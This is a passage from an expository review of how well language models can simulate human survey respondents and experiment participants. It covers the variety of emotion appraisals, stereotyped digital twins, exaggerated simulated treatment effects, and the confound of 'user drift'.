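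- **Between-emotion distance** is the distance between the clouds of two emotions, such as anger and guilt, averaged over all 105 pairs.
- **Within-emotion distance** is the distance between two random halves of the same cloud, averaged over many splits and all 15 emotions. If every angry scenario got nearly the same ratings, the halves would almost coincide and this distance would be small.

The separation ratio is the first divided by the second. The team also trained a simple classifier to predict the emotion from the 17 ratings. Its macro-F1 is the average of its F1 scores for the 15 emotions, and random guessing would score about 0.07. The other five models fall between QwQ 32B and Gemini 3.7 Flash on every measure in the table.

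| | Between emotions | Within an emotion | Ratio | Ratio with added noise | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.65 | 3.60 | 1.29 | – | 0.26 | – |
| QwQ 32B | 5.31 | 2.80 | 1.90 | 1.51 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.38 | 2.22 | 2.43 | 1.66 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.44 | 2.15 | 2.53 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The models' ratings separate emotions a little more than people's ratings do and vary much less within each emotion. The classifier mistook half of the disgust scenarios for contempt and 47% of the shame scenarios for guilt when it used human ratings, compared with 17% and 23% when it used the models' ratings. The newest models are the most categorical, so the variety in ratings has not become more human-like as models have improved.

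Responsibility accounts for some of the difference. In the models' ratings, pairs of emotions that differ in who is responsible were 1.11 to 1.19 times as far apart as pairs that don't. In people's ratings the ratio was 1.06, which was not statistically significant. A simulated Anna may therefore tie her feelings to blame more closely than a real accountant would.

Different models also gave similar answers. On average, two models' ratings of the same emotion differed by 2.37. For comparison, the team divided its human participants at random into eight groups and averaged the ratings in each; two of these groups differed by 4.14 on average. Mixing models from several companies may therefore add little variety to a simulated sample.

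### How much of this is noise?

Fewer than four people rated the typical scenario, so the human averages were noisy. Their reliability was only 0.44, which means more than half of their variation came from who happened to do the rating. This noise scatters the points inside each human cloud and blurs the borders between clouds, which would make people look less categorical than models.

The team tried to correct for this in two ways. It first estimated what the human ratio would be with an unlimited number of raters, and got 1.39, still well below the lowest model's ratio. Then it added as much noise to the models' ratings as the human averages contain. This second correction, shown in the table's "added noise" columns, removed more than half of the gap in the separation ratio for every model. It also raised the average distance between two models from 2.37 to 3.76, closing nearly four fifths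 of the gap to the human groups. The gap in the classifier result shrank least, with 65% to 80% of it remaining for each model. People's emotions do seem to be more varied than the models', but the uncorrected figures exaggerate the difference.

Naming the emotion in the prompt might also push a model toward a textbook case. When the team left the name out, the models' clouds moved closer together, but every model remained more categorical than people, who had always seen the name. Without the name, however, the models described the intended emotion in only about half of the scenarios, and never for contempt. In the scenarios where they did describe it, the models' ratios were 1.51 to 1.85 and people's were 1.24 to 1.33.

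All the participants lived in the United States. The team expects that the models would have looked even more uniform compared with a more diverse group, which is plausible but untested.

For simulating a population, the biggest limitation is that the team averaged the raters before comparing them with models. The results therefore show that anger varies too little from one situation to another, but not whether it varies too little from one simulated person to another. The data do suggest that people have consistent appraisal habits. The team measured how each participant's ratings departed from everyone else's on half of the scenarios, and these departures correlated at 0.66 with the same person's departures on the other half. If Anna takes criticism hard, this should show in her reactions to many events, and a simulation that gives every accountant the same habits will miss it. The four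 small models in Sun and colleagues' study were poor at predicting which appraisals readers would disagree about, which suggests that such differences are hard to simulate.

### Can a persona bring the variety back?

An obvious way to make simulated people differ is to assign the model different personas. The Penn State team varied nationality first, using personas from the United States, Mexico, Nigeria, Denmark and Japan. None of them changed any model's appraisals by a statistically detectable amount. The study has no ratings from people in the last four countries, so we can't tell from it how large the differences should have been, but psychologists have found that people from different cultures appraise the same situations differently.

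Nationality may matter more for other questions. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues that compared models with 67,201 people in 74 countries who had answered a survey on economic preferences. The models reproduced most of the differences between demographic groups but only about half of the cultural differences.

Personality personas had much larger effects. The team described a person as high or low on each of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and compared the models' ratings with those they gave without a persona. All eight models rated situations as needing more effort when they played a highly neurotic person, which makes sense. Low openness changed the ratings for 47% of the combinations of emotion and appraisal question, while high openness changed them for only 4%, so the models'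 answers without a persona were already close to those they gave as a highly open person.

These personas made the models less categorical, but in 81% of model-persona combinations they also moved the ratings further from the human ones. The team considers this a drawback, but it may be a smaller one than it looks, because the human ratings are averages over ordinary Americans, and a very disagreeable person should differ from the average. Researchers would need ratings from people whose personalities they had measured to find out whether the personas moved the ratings in the right direction.

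### When does the variety disappear?

In Olmo 3 7B, an open model tested at six stages of its training, the scenarios within an emotion were already too alike after pretraining, when the model had only learned to continue general text. The similarity therefore appeared before the training that makes chatbots helpful and inoffensive, which is a common explanation for uniform answers. After pretraining, the emotions were also less separated than people's. They moved apart mainly during the next stage, midtraining, which used a lot of text containing reasoning. The later stages, which taught the model to follow instructions and give preferred answers, barely changed the distances within or between emotions, although they made the model more certain of each rating.

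If other models develop in the same way, a researcher can't recover the missing variety by using a version from before chat training. But the team tested only one small model and recorded only its most probable rating at each stage. If an early version were asked repeatedly, its ratings might vary considerably, and this method wouldn't detect that.

### Too little spread, too much stereotype

Survey researchers noticed early that simulated respondents lacked variety. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT play 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Study. Each prompt described a persona with details such as age, race, income, party and ideology. Answering as that persona, ChatGPT rated social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), the same scale the real respondents had used.

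The overall average ratings all fell within one standard deviation of the human averages, but the simulated ratings varied less than the human ratings. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans showed a similar exaggeration, often by 10 to 20 points. Bisbee and colleagues also estimated how each personal characteristic related to each rating. Of these estimates, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, and in about a third of those cases the relationship ran in the opposite direction.

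Too little spread and too much difference between groups make a planned study look easier than it is. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the gap between how partisans feel about their own party and the other one has grown since 2012. To have a 99% chance of detecting a real change at the usual significance level, the number of people needed is roughly

n ≈ (4.29 × standard deviation / change)².

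In the human data, the change was 7.8 points and the standard deviation was 31.4, so the study needs about 300 people. In ChatGPT's answers, the change was 12.5 points and the standard deviation was 16.1, so a researcher relying on them would estimate that about 31 people are enough. Bisbee and colleagues' more exact calculation gives 33. The smaller standard deviation alone makes the estimate almost four times too small, and the exaggerated change accounts for the rest of the error.

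That study used GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete, but the problem persists. Park and colleagues measured it with Claude Opus 5.5 by simulating 1,052 Americans twice, once from demographic details alone and once from a long interview combined with survey answers.

| | Demographics only | Interview and surveys | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers (standard deviation, people = 1) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
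| Average strength of the correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average strength of the correlation between an attitude and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

When the prompt gives only demographics, a simulated person's politics predicts their other opinions far too well. The richer prompt removed slightly more than half of each distortion. The older GPT-4o lost little spread even with demographics only, so the loss varies by model and isn't always smaller in newer ones.

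Bias can also be hard to correct because its direction changes with the topic. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a 2025 study by Boelaert and colleagues, which found that a model's answers on one topic tend to cluster on one side of human answers, but the side varies unpredictably from topic to topic. A researcher who worked out a correction for questions about trust couldn't safely apply it to questions about blame.

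In the same year, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argued that language models misportray identity groups and flatten them. A model misportrays a group if it gets the typical member wrong, and flattens it if it makes the members too alike. Either can happen without the other. Suppose older women feel somewhat more guilt than other people after an accusation like Anna's. A simulation could reproduce that average and still flatten the group by giving every older woman the same level of guilt. A developer who tested a chatbot on these simulated women would never see how the chatbot handles an older woman who is angry, and might design replies that treat her as if she were blaming herself.

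More information about each person should reduce flattening, but the evidence conflicts. Park and colleagues also ran a generic simulation that was given no information about the person. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the generic one on 75% of answers and with the person they represented on only 61%. Simulations given the interview and surveys agreed with the generic one on 64% and with the person on 73%.

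Peng and colleagues found no such reversal in their digital twins, despite the twins' detailed profiles. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was 25.2% of the scale's length away from the person's own answer, but 17.5% away from the answer of a simulation given no personal information and 13.2% away from that of a simulation given only demographics. Peng and colleagues conclude that twins rely heavily on stereotypes.

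The comparison is a little unfair to the twins, because people's answers contain noise that a second simulation doesn't share. When people in the same dataset answered earlier questions twice, their second answers differed from their first by about 0.18 of the scale, so even a perfect twin would probably have been further from the person than 0.132. The extra information improved the twins very little, which is a clearer sign of stereotyping.

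### Can a model predict one particular person?

A simulated sample can have the right average and spread even when its individual answers don't match those of the people they represent. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that shuffling the simulated answers among the participants would change neither the average nor the spread.

Park and colleagues' method gives the model an unusually good chance of simulating individuals accurately. A computer program interviewed each participant by voice for about two hours, starting with requests such as "Tell me the story of your life" and asking follow-up questions. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. The model received each person's transcript, with or without survey answers, and then predicted their answers to other questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running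 American survey on subjects such as politics, religion and family.

Given only demographics, the model picked the person's own answer 60.4% of the time, barely more than the 59.3% from always choosing the most common answer. The interview raised this to 69.4%, and the interview and surveys together raised it to the 72.8% reported earlier. A randomly chosen fifth of the interview gave 67.1%.

Part of this success comes from the model finding answers in the interviews. Participants directly stated the answer to about one question in ten, and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten more. If a man mentions that he is a full-time student, for example, the model can infer that he probably has no supervisor at work. This is a good way to predict answers, but only if the interview covered the relevant subject. A two-hour interview about Anna's childhood, health and politics might contain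 nothing about how she takes criticism from colleagues.

The interview also didn't help the model predict how people behaved in economic games, where they shared or risked real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographics only and 0.29 with all the information, including the interview. Guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's accounts of their lives are evidently less useful for predicting such choices than for predicting their opinions.

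In a harder test, Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to misinformation, and put the same questions to the digital twins and to the people those twins were modeled on.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

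Twins built from the full profile were not significantly more accurate than those built from demographic facts alone, though the full profile helped slightly in telling people apart. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not clearly improve on GPT-4.1. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so a study based on them would represent those groups better than others.

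One outcome in these studies is close to an appraisal: participants in an experiment on feelings rated how much they lacked control. Simulations based on demographics correlated with people's ratings at 0.105, and full twins at 0.555. This suggests that a detailed profile can help when it contains relevant information. It doesn't show that appraisals in general are easier to predict, because Peng and colleagues chose this example for being so striking.

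Much of the gap between the two studies is probably due to their different questions. Park and colleagues asked about attitudes and circumstances that often come up in a life story, while many of Peng and colleagues' tasks had little to do with the profile. The studies also used different measures, and guessing common answers does not raise a correlation across people.

### Would an ordinary statistical program do as well?

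Park and colleagues also tested a program made of decision trees, trained on other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. It used demographics and the other survey answers but no interviews, and it was right 72.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview and surveys. The language model's advantage is that it can be used on a question that nobody has answered yet.

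*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a random forest, a statistical program that combines many decision trees, predicted Taiwanese survey answers better than three open language models did. The data came from a telephone survey that followed the 2024 elections. The researchers gave the language models five demographic facts about each respondent and the person's answers to 28 questions, and asked them to predict the person's answers to 14 others. The prompt also included the overall distribution of answers to each target question. The random forest was trained on about 960 other respondents.

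| Method | Exact answers | Spread (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everybody | 46.6% | – |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| Random forest | 58.3% | 0.72 |

Ku and colleagues note that the best language model reached about 90% of the forest's accuracy without any training examples. However, always guessing the most common answer would achieve most of that accuracy. Qwen3.5 was 5.5 points more accurate than this baseline and the forest was 11.7 points more accurate, so the model achieved a little under half of the forest's improvement.

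The models did as well as the forest on which party would best improve welfare, an answer that is easy to predict from a respondent's own party. They did worst on whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification, averaging 23.3% correct, compared with the forest's 56.1%. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models hedge on such a sensitive subject. But hedging should push answers toward the middle of the scale, and two of the three models spread their answers more widely than people did.

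The last column of the table shows that the forest also lost spread, even though it was the most accurate. This is what good predictions do. If a method keeps its squared errors as small as possible, and its predictions correlate at r with people's answers, then

standard deviation of the predictions = r × standard deviation of the answers.

At a correlation of 0.20, the best predictions would vary only a fifth as much as people do. Like the observer who always puts Anna's anger at 6, they would be too uniform to represent a population. To build a realistic sample of a hundred accountants, the model should estimate how likely each level of anger is and draw each accountant's answer from those probabilities. The sample will vary as much as real accountants do only if the probabilities are right, and it still won't show which individual accountants are furious.

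## Can simulations predict how an experiment changes people's responses?

Language models often predict correctly which way a treatment will move people's average response, and which of several very different treatments will move it most. They are much worse at predicting the size of the change, which they usually overestimate. A psychologist can therefore use them to choose which chatbot replies to test on people, but she still has to run the test to find out how well a reply works.

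### Forecasting and simulating

Suppose the psychologist plans to show reply A to 200 people and reply B to 200 others, then compare their anger. She can use a language model to predict the result in two ways. She can ask for a forecast by describing the whole experiment in one prompt and asking how much the two groups' average anger will differ. Or she can run a simulation by writing 400 persona prompts, adding reply A to half of them and reply B to the rest, and having the model rate each simulated person's anger. The simulated effect is the difference between the two groups' averages.

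When the model forecasts, it has both replies in its context and can compare them. It may also infer from the description which result the psychologist hopes for. In a simulation, each run contains only one reply, just as a human participant would see only one. The simulation also shows how the ratings vary. But any other difference between the two sets of runs is counted as part of the effect, including any change in the unstated traits of the simulated people (user drift).

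The same model can give different answers when it simulates an experiment and when it forecasts the results. *Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2026) used a language model both to propose experiments and to play the participants. When asked to forecast the results, the model predicted the direction of effects well but was unreliable about their size. In an auction, the simulated results closely matched auction theory, but the model's forecasts of the final price were inaccurate. The comparison involves no human data, so it shows only that a simulation can bring out information that a forecast misses.

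Forecasting takes far fewer runs, which makes it attractive for large collections of past studies. For example, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) built an automated system to predict the outcomes of field experiments and applied it to 276 experiments.

### Seventy American survey experiments

The main evidence for simulation comes from *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, which Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer published in *Nature* in July 2026. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative US samples. Together the experiments had 119,330 participants and measured 469 effects.

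Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, the material from one condition of an experiment, and the survey question, and asked it to estimate how that person would answer. They did this for a representative range of people in each condition. Then they compared the average simulated answers across conditions, as the original researchers had done with participants' real answers.

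The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, had reported a correlation of 0.85 on slightly different data (476 effects and 105,165 participants). In the published version, GPT-4 was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts, which are hard to match because pooling cancels out many individual errors.

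GPT-4's training data might have included reports of some of these experiments, so the team looked separately at studies that nobody had published or posted online by the model's training cutoff. The correlation remained high for these studies (0.90 in the working paper), so memorised results can't explain most of the success.

The correlations were also high for well-known open-weight models, which researchers can download and keep. This helps anyone who wants to repeat the work because, as Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology points out in a commentary on the study, companies can change or retire a model like GPT-4 without notice. He adds that GPT-4 did broadly well across demographic groups, with some differences in accuracy that favoured white and Republican samples.

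### Right order, double the size

The simulated effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A high correlation doesn't rule this out, as an invented example shows. Suppose four chatbot replies reduce people's anger by different amounts compared with a neutral reply, and a simulator doubles every effect:

| Reply | Real change in anger | Simulated change |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathises | −0.5 | −1 |
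| Asks what happened | −1 | −2 |
| Suggests a kinder reading of the remark | −1.5 | −3 |
| Offers to help plan a talk | −2 | −4 |

The correlation is 1, because multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves a correlation unchanged. The psychologist would correctly pick the last reply, but she would expect it to lower anger by 4 points when it actually lowers anger by 2. A study planned around the simulated effect would have only about a quarter of the participants it needs.

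The simulator's average error in the table is 1.25 points. A simulator that predicted no change for any reply would have the same average error, because for any real effect x,

|2x − x| = |0 − x| = |x|.

A simulator that doubles every effect makes errors as large as those of a simulator that always predicts zero, but the psychologist can use only the first to decide which reply to choose.

The size of the exaggeration varies, so halving every prediction would not reliably correct it. In Park and colleagues' simulations, the exaggeration was typically almost fivefold. To find the right correction for her own simulated replies, the psychologist needs human results from similar experiments.

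Small real effects also make it easy to match human results by accident. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, a 2026 reanalysis of the predictions from the *Nature* study, compares GPT-4 with a "zero reference" that always predicts no effect. The test allows a margin of 0.20 standard deviations around the human effect, so a prediction of zero falls within the margin when the real effect is 0.10. Across 1,678 comparisons between conditions, the zero reference also passed in about 70% of the cases where GPT-4 passed.

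GPT-4 still did better than random noise would. The original researchers had hypotheses about 156 of the comparisons. GPT-4 passed and the zero reference failed in 10 to 22 of these, depending on the details of the analysis. A simulator that didn't respond to the treatments, but had as much random variation as GPT-4, would have done so in fewer than two.

### Treatments that resemble one another

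Ranking effects is easier when they differ a lot. If a simulator's estimates are off by around 0.3 points in either direction, it will correctly rank a reply that lowers anger by 4 points above one that lowers it by 1, but it may easily reverse the order of two replies that lower anger by 1.0 and 1.2.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many treatments at once, usually for the same purpose, such as getting people vaccinated. GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the measured effects than they did for the 70 survey experiments, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts. A psychologist choosing between forty wordings of a sympathetic reply has much the same task as someone predicting a megastudy, so she should expect the weaker performance.

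### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Ashokkumar and colleagues could compare simulated effects with real ones because somebody had already run the experiments. For a new experiment, a researcher may only be able to check whether simulated answers resemble real answers to an existing survey. Li and Ji argue that passing this check is little evidence that a model can predict effects. A model can predict much of what people say about climate change from their politics and education, but an effect is the change an intervention causes, which can't be predicted from background facts alone.

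Li and Ji's main data come from the 62-country climate experiment, which randomly assigned people to one of 11 interventions or to none. Participants in one intervention were told how many scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and those in another wrote a letter to a future generation. Li and Ji simulated three outcomes: belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and the number of trees earned in the tedious task. They compared the three language models with two ordinary regression methods fitted to human answers. All errors are in points on a 0-to-100 scale.

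| | Average error in a person's answer | Average error in an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Two regression methods | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models' errors in the effects were about twice as large as the other approach's, although the two approaches look nearly equivalent in the first column.

Li and Ji chose a prompt for its realism, which included answers from six people similar to the person being simulated. This prompt raised Claude 3 Haiku's average error in the effects on tree planting from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The six people in each prompt came from the same experimental condition as the person being simulated, so chance differences between the people chosen for different conditions may have shown up as simulated effects.

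Li and Ji also rewrote three of the interventions to see whether the simulated effects followed the argument. One version only paraphrased the text, one removed its argument and one reversed the argument. Reversing the message about scientific consensus lowered GPT-4o-mini's simulated effect on belief by 4.5 points and on policy support by 3.7, as one would expect. For tree planting, removing the argument raised the simulated effect by 3.5 points, while reversing it lowered the effect by 1.3, so the simulated effects on this behavior evidently did not follow the argument coherently.

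A developer can run a similar check without any human data. If reply B calms the simulated Anna because it offers practical help, the same reply without the offer should calm her less. If it doesn't, the developer has good reason to distrust the simulation, though a simulation that passes may still get the size of the effect wrong.

The human effects in this study are imprecise because its 59,508 participants were split across 62 countries and 12 groups, which leaves about 80 people per group in each country. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone will shift a measured effect in one country by around 4 points. Some of the reported error is noise in the human data, and it would also weaken the correlation between accurate answers and accurate effects, which was only 0.10. The noise doesn't explain the gap in the table, because Li and Ji compared both kinds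 of prediction with the same human effects. They also found no consistent relationship between accurate answers and accurate effects in two further experiments on climate messages, with 20,785 participants in total.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies conflict less than their correlations of 0.85 and 0.10 suggest, because the correlations measure different things and one simulator could produce both. The 0.85 means that experiments with larger real effects generally had larger simulated effects. The 0.10 means that simulated effects were barely more likely to be accurate in countries where simulated answers were more accurate.

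The experiments also differ. Ashokkumar and colleagues' main collection contains surveys of Americans on many subjects, simulated with GPT-4. Li and Ji used cheaper models on 11 interventions that all served the same cause, in countries from Chile to Morocco, and their largest errors were on the one outcome that measured behaviour. The *Nature* study's correlations were lower for megastudies, which also gives reason to expect weaker results under Li and Ji's conditions.

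Both teams found that the sizes of simulated effects can't be accepted without checking, and both see a use for simulation in choosing what to test on people. Researchers have some reason to trust the simulated ranking of treatments in a new survey experiment if it resembles the 70 in the *Nature* study. Li and Ji's results show that realistic answers can't replace this kind of evidence from past experiments. Neither study tested how people in distress react to a chatbot's reply.

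### Forecasting reactions to anger

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, used an experiment much closer to emotion. In it, 7,665 people from 23 countries each saw or read about someone responding to an incident at work, angrily in one condition and neutrally or sadly in the other. Participants then rated the person's competence, warmth, dominance, assertiveness and status, and how far the person seemed out of control. Calculating the effect of anger on each of these six ratings for each combination of the rated person's gender and the participant's gender gave 24 effects.

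Lippert and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast all 24 effects without simulating any participants. They averaged 50 forecasts from GPT-4 and the 43 usable ones from GPT-3.5. The experiment's results were still unpublished, but the researchers who wrote the prompt knew them. The table also includes forecasts by researchers and by people from a university's participant pool. The people from the pool made these forecasts before they had any help from a chatbot or the internet.

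| Average forecast of | Correlation with the real effects | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| 119 researchers | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| University participants, first group | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| University participants, second group | 0.84 | 0.17 |

GPT-4 forecast the effects about as well as the researchers did. Its result looks less impressive next to the university participants, because one group's average forecast correlated more strongly with the actual effects than GPT-4's did. However, both university groups had larger squared errors than GPT-3.5, even though GPT-3.5's forecasts were nearly useless for ranking the effects.

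The high correlations also came from the easy part of the task, predicting how the six ratings differed from one another. Lippert and colleagues explain that most of the variation was between these ratings because the sex of the angry person and of the participant made unexpectedly little difference. A forecaster who knew roughly how anger affects each rating could do very well by giving the same six predictions for men and women. But the experiment followed up an earlier finding that anger raises men's status and causes a backlash against women. The researchers overestimated this gender bias, which did not reliably appear, and their forecasts still correlated with the results at 0.87.

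In a second study, access to a GPT-4 chatbot reduced the university participants' median squared error from 0.27 to 0.23. Internet searches reduced it from 0.30 to 0.28, and the two improvements did not differ significantly.

These forecasts all concern how people judge someone else's anger. They might help predict what Anna's colleagues will think if she loses her temper, but they are only indirect evidence about how angry she will be.

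### Same direction, different sizes

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, had GPT-4 play the participants in 154 published psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of 618 main effects, which are overall differences between conditions. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, report that GPT-4 has done worse on interactions in such replications, reproducing 46% to 63% of them. An interaction is a difference that depends on something else, as when reply B helps conscientious people more than careless ones. GPT-4 also tended to produce larger effects than people did, and sometimes produced a significant effect where the original study had found none.

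Hoq and Weninger compared three models with 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. For 244 of the people, each headline carried a label, supposedly from an AI system, such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate". The other 278 saw no labels. The models then gave a rating for every person, headline and condition in the human data, based on a short persona that included the person's politics.

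| | Higher rating for headlines from one's own political side than from the other | Share of variation due to the labels | Correlation with human changes, by headline and political group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 points | 0.3% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 points | 0.2% | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.18 points | 0.1% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | About 0 | 16.8% | 0.72 |

The share of variation is partial eta squared, which leaves out variation due to the other factors in the analysis. Labels changed the average rating in the same direction in people and all three models, but their share of variation was more than fifty times as large in Llama as in people. GPT-5.2 came close to both human figures, so newer and larger models may exaggerate effects less. One experiment can't establish that, particularly as the labels had a tiny effect on people.

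The last column compares how the labels changed ratings of particular headlines. Even Llama reached 0.72, although it greatly exaggerated the overall response. Part of this agreement may be easy to achieve, since a simulator that just raised its rating after a favourable label and lowered it after an unfavourable one would probably get the direction of many changes right.

Some experiments study groups because people's reactions can also depend on other people. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o. In one, participants chose a response to an epidemic, and the text described the outcomes as either lives saved or lives lost. In another, they judged whether a damaging military incident was deliberate, and the number of deaths varied. The third varied the supposed author of a proposal.

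When simulated participants decided alone, the effects in all three experiments matched the human ones in direction and statistical significance. The simulated participants also deliberated in groups, either as equals or as advisers to a leader. The simulated effect had the same direction as the human effect in five of the six group comparisons. Random guessing would match at least five about 11% of the time, so this result is encouraging but weak evidence by itself. The epidemic problem is also a standard example of framing, so GPT-4o may have learned the answer from accounts of earlier studies.

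### Can a model learn from past experiments?

If models exaggerate effects because they learned about people mainly from text, training them on real experiments might help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses by 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They then fine-tuned open models, which means they trained them further, on individual participants' responses.

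On experiments left out of its training, their best model, Socrates-Qwen-14B, predicted distributions of answers that were 36% closer to the human ones than those of the same model without fine-tuning, and 15% closer than GPT-4o's. The improvement was 71% when the model was trained on some conditions of an experiment and tested on the others. Fine-tuning also reduced differences in accuracy between demographic groups by 10.6% on the team's measure of bias.

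These figures measure how well the model predicts answers within conditions, so Li and Ji's objection applies to them. The 71% improvement may come partly from learning how participants in that experiment usually answer. That would bring predictions for a new condition close to the human answers even if the model failed to predict the condition's effect.

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tests how well fine-tuned models predict the effects of interventions. It uses two trials, one in Sweden and one in Ghana, that tried to increase vaccination with incentives and nudges and measured whether people actually got vaccinated. Across the trials' eight comparisons, the models largely reproduced the effects in the pilot data used to train them, including any part that was due to chance. The human effects in the trials were also imprecise, so it is often unclear whether a model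 got an effect right or underestimated it.

GPT-4o stood out by reproducing the published Swedish effect, and Qwen3 32B by agreeing fully with the results in Ghana. In both cases, however, the model may have seen the published paper during training.

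## Is it the same simulated person in both conditions?

Two copies of Anna that receive different chatbot replies may not be the same person. Her persona prompt covers only a few of her traits, and the model fills in the rest partly from the reply. The simulation may therefore lack the advantage it seems to have over human experiments, none of which can put the same person in both conditions.

In *Simulating Crisis Cognition*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied emergency messages by simulating 1,813 people in a hurricane, assuming that each person stayed the same across conditions. The persona prompt described each person mainly by a score for neuroticism, or how easily the person becomes anxious. The model received the wind speed and a message, reasoned about the person's risk, and then wrote the person's reply. GPT-4o rated the anxiety in each reply from 1 to 10, and a program counted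 survival actions such as evacuating or shutting off the gas.

The table gives the anxiety score followed by the action score.

| Message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions only | 5.75, 0.75 | 7.75, 0.46 | 6.43, 0.69 |
| Reassurance and instructions together | 4.83, 0.10 | 5.82, 0.05 | 3.30, 0.18 |
| Reassurance first, instructions later | 3.57, 4.47 | 7.17, 4.83 | 3.68, 5.74 |

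Giving reassurance and instructions together calmed the simulated people, but they planned almost nothing. Reassuring them first produced by far the most planning. Yuan and colleagues call their data "perfect counterfactual pairs" because only the message differs within a pair. They call their findings "computational hypotheses" for later human studies. No human received any of the messages. Two graduate students rated 100 of the simulated replies, but only to check the automatic scoring.

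Yuan and colleagues also argue that no hidden trait can distort the comparison, because the persona and the storm are explicit inputs and the message is assigned at random. This is true of everything written in the prompt, but the argument doesn't cover whatever the model assumes about the person after reading the message.

In one of the paper's pairs of replies, a persona with a neuroticism score of 0.88 received only instructions and said she didn't know if she could carry them out safely. After reassurance, the same persona produced an eight-point action plan that ended, "We will get through this." Reassurance may have helped a frightened person think clearly, but the second reply could also have come from someone who was competent and experienced all along, which the persona prompt doesn't rule out.

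Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, points out that running one persona prompt in two conditions measures a difference between prompts, which is not necessarily the effect on one stable person. This distinction matters for interpreting the crisis study.

### How the condition changes the person

In *The Illusion of Intervention*, a Google DeepMind study, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this problem user drift. Their example is a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in general terms. To keep the conversation coherent, the model may play a serious athlete with the technical coach and a less active man with the other. If the less active man is more satisfied, his coach may be better, or he may just be easier to please.

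The inference is reasonable, because in the text that models learn from, people who have technical conversations about training are probably more often athletes. But the model infers whether the simulated person is an athlete after the coach's words are already in its context, whereas a human participant either was or wasn't an athlete before he met the coach.

Let A be the condition, L the traits stated in the persona prompt, X the full person including the unstated traits, and Y the reaction. For people who match the prompt, the average reaction to condition a is

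Σₓ E[Y(a) | X = x] · P(X = x | L).

This takes the average reaction of each kind of person and weights it by how common that kind is among people with traits L. The weights don't depend on the condition, because random assignment gives both coaches the same mix of people. The simulated average is

Σₓ E[Y(a) | X = x] · P(X = x | A = a, L).

Here the weights given to each kind of person do depend on the condition. Even if the model predicts each kind of person's reaction exactly, it will get the effect wrong when it simulates a different mix of people in each condition.

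Suppose athletes rate any health coach 8 out of 10 and other people rate any coach 4. The choice of coach makes no difference to anyone. But the technical coach leads the model to make 80% of its simulated users athletes, and the general coach only 20%:

| | Athletes | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Technical coach | 80% | 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2 |
| General coach | 20% | 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.8 |
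| Simulated effect | | 2.4 |

The true effect is zero, so all 2.4 points come from drift. In a human experiment where half the participants were athletes, both coaches would average 6.

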